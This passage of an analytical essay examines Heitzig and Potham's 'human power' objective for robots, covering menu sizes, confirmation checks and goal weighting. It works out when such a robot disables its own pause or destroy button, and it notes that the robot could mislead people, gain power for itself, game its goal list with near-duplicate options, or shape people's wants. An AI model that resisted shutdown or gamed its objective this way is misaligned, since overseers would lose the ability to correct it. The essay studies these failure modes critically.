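|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 |
| 5 | 83% | 1.80 |
| 10 | 69% | 2.25 |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 |
| 40 | 34% | 2.21 |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 |

With the best menu, she gets the wrong thing almost half the time. Better judgement on her part would not change this much, because the best menu would then be longer and she would make mistakes about as often as before. Substituting the best k into the formula for p gives roughly (ζ − 1)/ζ, which is ½ for ζ = 2 however large β is. For her to succeed at least nine times in ten, ζ would have to be about 10, and with β = 3 the best menu would have two options.

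The result also depends on the assumption that every extra option makes a mistake more likely. Experiments on choice overload have not shown that larger menus generally make people worse off, so a robot would have to estimate β for each person and kind of choice.

### Asking for confirmation

The robot can use the same kind of calculation to decide when to check an order before acting on it. Suppose a person wants it to do either A or B, and has a 10 per cent chance of pressing the wrong button each time. The robot can require her to give the order k times in all. If her orders differ, they start again.

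With γ = 0.99, the chance of attaining her goal, discounted for delay, is 0.891 if the robot obeys at once. It rises to 0.964 if the robot asks for confirmation once and falls to 0.958 if it asks twice, so the robot asks once. In the 2025 version of the paper, the robot asked twice at the same error rate. If she made mistakes only 1 per cent of the time, the delay would lower the discounted chance slightly more than the check would raise it, and the robot would obey immediately.

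A robot that maximises empowerment would have no such reason to check, because empowerment does not account for human mistakes. Heitzig and Potham's robot could not keep both options open by asking forever, because if it never acted, she could attain neither A nor B, and her power would fall.

### Whether the robot lets people switch it off

A person's options can also include pausing or destroying a robot. Heitzig and Potham consider a robot that can enable or disable its own pause and destroy buttons. Each working button adds one bit to the person's power, but she can attain fewer goals while the robot is not helping her. They conclude that the robot will usually disable the destroy button, because she would permanently lose its help if she pressed it. It will usually leave the pause button working, unless it expects her to press either button too often or its help makes too much difference.

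We can work out the condition for the pause button with one person and the parameters for inequality between people and over time both set to 1. The robot's objective then loses 1/n at every step, where n is the number of goals she can attain. A working pause button doubles n, since she can combine every goal with having the robot either running or paused. Suppose she can attain r times as many goals while it is running as while it is paused, and will choose to have it paused with probability p at each step. Over time, the average loss is (1 − γp + γpr)/2n with the button and 1/n without it, where γ is now the robot's own discount factor. The robot leaves the button working if

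γp(r − 1) < 1.

If the robot triples the number of goals she can attain, it keeps the button unless she would have the robot paused more than about half the time. In Heitzig and Potham's example, running and paused differ by ten bits, and they find that the robot keeps the button as long as p is below about 1/11. But their proof uses a power of the number of bits, y^(−ξη), where their equation for long-term power requires 2^(−ξηy). With the equation as stated, ten bits make r = 1,024, and the robot disables the button if p is above about one in a thousand.

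Either way, the robot is most likely to disable the button for someone who would often use it. The value r is the robot's own estimate of how helpful it is, and a person may want to pause the robot because she thinks that estimate is too high. The formula also counts control over the robot as a yes-or-no choice worth one bit, the same as a choice between two colours of car. Sen objected to counting options for this reason, and here the stakes could be very high.

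Heitzig and Potham list the robot's refusal to be paused or destroyed among the side effects of their objective. They also say the robot might gain more power for itself than it gives people, and might mislead people about one another's behaviour if false beliefs would help them attain their goals. They say it is unclear whether such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase human power as the formula measures it. This defence is weak if the formula leaves something out, as they expect it does. They call for independent attempts to find faults in the whole approach, including the robot's model of human behaviour. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig, do not claim that either power or empowerment would be a safe objective by itself.

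There is little experimental evidence so far. The 2025 paper describes a small grid in which a locked door separates one person from part of the space. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. This is encouraging, but a robot that maximised empowerment would have much the same reasons to open the door, and a test with only one person cannot show how the robot would share power among several. A companion paper with larger tests, announced in the 2026 paper, does not seem to have appeared as of early December 2026.

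### Which goals are on the list

Heitzig and Potham do not compare their measure with freedom rankings, but it is easy to test on the example of the train and the two cars. If a person can attain some goals with certainty and equally quickly, and cannot attain the others at all, then C has the same value for every attainable goal. The formula therefore ranks situations by how many goals are attainable. A goal is a set of outcomes, just as an attribute is a set of options, so this is the attribute formula with equal weights.

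The result for the cars depends on which goals we list. As before, the train has no particular colour.

| Goals on the list | {red car, blue car} | {train, red car} |
|---|---|---|
| Each single outcome | 2 | 2 |
| Every non-empty set of the three outcomes | 6 | 6 |
| "A car" and "a train" | 1 | 2 |
| "A car", "a train", "something red" and "something blue" | 3 | 3 |
| "Something red" and "something blue" | 2 | 1 |

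Listing every possible goal, which may seem the most neutral choice, gives the same ranking as the cardinality rule. With n possible outcomes, a menu of k options fails to attain only the goals made up entirely of outcomes missing from the menu. It therefore attains 2ⁿ − 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ goals, whichever k options it contains.

Heitzig and Potham require every state to belong to at least one goal. This excludes the list of colours alone, because the train would belong to none of its goals. The other four lists meet the requirement, and the axioms give no basis for choosing among them.

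Heitzig and Potham's axioms resemble those of Pattanaik and Xu. Neutrality is similar to indifference between no-choice situations, the requirement that power rises with each C is similar to strict monotonicity, and both lists include a form of independence. However, Heitzig and Potham's conditions apply to goals rather than options. When each goal is a single outcome, this makes no difference and we end up counting options. When several outcomes satisfy the same goal, independence can hold for goals but fail for options. For example, adding a red car to {train} makes the goal "a car" achievable, but adding it to {blue car} doesn't, because that goal was already achievable. The measure can therefore reward variety, but only if whoever writes the list of goals has already grouped the outcomes.

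Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the list of goals can distort the result, because some goals come in many more variations than others. They suggest avoiding this by making each possible state of the world its own goal. That would restore the tie in the first line of the table, but it would also make the ranking depend on how finely the robot's model divides up the world. In their 2025 paper, they warned that single-state goals cause problems when someone refines the model.

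### Raising the count with near-duplicates

Scoring two cars the same as a car and a train is a minor problem when a person is comparing two given menus. It is more serious when a robot can create new options and looks for the easiest way to raise the score. Suppose a commuter has a red car, and every distinct outcome counts as a goal. If she never makes mistakes, adding a train raises her power from 0 bits to 1. Offering her the same car in seven more shades instead raises it to 3 bits and may cost far less. If the only goals were "a car" and "a train", the extra shades would add nothing.

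The limit on menu size does not prevent this, because it restricts how many options the robot puts on one menu but not how similar they are. Nineteen shades of red do as well as nineteen ways to travel. The robot can also offer several menus in a row, such as nineteen colours for the car, then nineteen seat covers, then nineteen floor mats. If every combination counts as a separate goal, the axiom about unrelated situations makes the powers add up. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, the three menus together give her about 7.2 bits, before a small discount for delay. Her chance of getting the exact combination she had in mind is about 15 per cent.

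Soft maximisation makes the robot pursue such tricks less single-mindedly but does not remove its incentive to use them. A better list of goals would help more. Heitzig and Potham hope to derive the list from what large language models have learned about the goals people generally have. These goals tend to be coarse. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues observe that we care whether a room is clean, not where each particle of dust is. A list of such goals would probably include getting to work by car but leave out most combinations of seat covers and floor mats.

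But the robot may be able to influence the list, or the model of the world that defines its goals. Heitzig and Potham worry that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models and goal sets. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues write that a robot maximising power can game the choice of goals, and say they study this problem and a possible fix in a separate manuscript. To prevent this, the list would have to be outside the robot's control, and someone else would have to decide how finely to divide people's goals.

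### Weighting goals by what people are likely to want

Heitzig and Potham also suggest replacing the plain sum over goals with an average weighted by how likely the person is to have each goal. The robot would learn these weights from her behaviour and keep revising them:

I(s) = log₂ Σ w(g) · C(s, g)^ζ.

This could deal with near-duplicates if the list includes broad goals. Suppose "a car" and "a train" each have a weight of 0.45, and "something red" and "something blue" each have 0.05. The set with a red car and a blue car now scores 0.55, and the set with a train and a red car scores 0.95. The two sets tied under equal weights. Adding cars in seven more shades would raise a set's score very little.

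Weights are not enough if every goal is a single outcome. A menu's score is then the sum of its options' weights, and as we saw earlier, no such sum ranks a car and a train above both two cars and two trains. The robot would have to learn that someone who wants the red car would usually be content with the blue one, and separate weights for each outcome don't contain that information.

The more serious problem arises when the robot learns a lot about her. If it becomes certain that she will want a car, the weight of "a train" falls to zero, and {car} scores as much as {car, train}. The robot is then free to cancel her rail pass, just like the system with a fixed objective. Heitzig and Potham present this as a scale, with a robot that ignores her actual goals at one end and an ordinary assistant at the other. The designer would choose a position on it by adjusting how quickly the robot learns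 and forgets.

A robot that forgets quickly enough will always give some weight to the train. This protects a commuter who changes her mind, but does little to protect Ann, who would never criticise the government. As evidence of her loyalty accumulates, the robot comes to give so little weight to her freedom to criticise the government that a modest gain elsewhere could outweigh it.

Once Bob has got used to the ban on medical schools and says he would rather farm, a robot that learns from him will give less weight to his becoming a doctor, so lifting the ban will add less to his measured power than before. The robot could even raise his score by encouraging him to want what he can already have. Giving every goal a fixed minimum weight would preserve some reason to lift the ban, but every shade of car on the list would get that minimum too, and enough of them could outweigh becoming a doctor.
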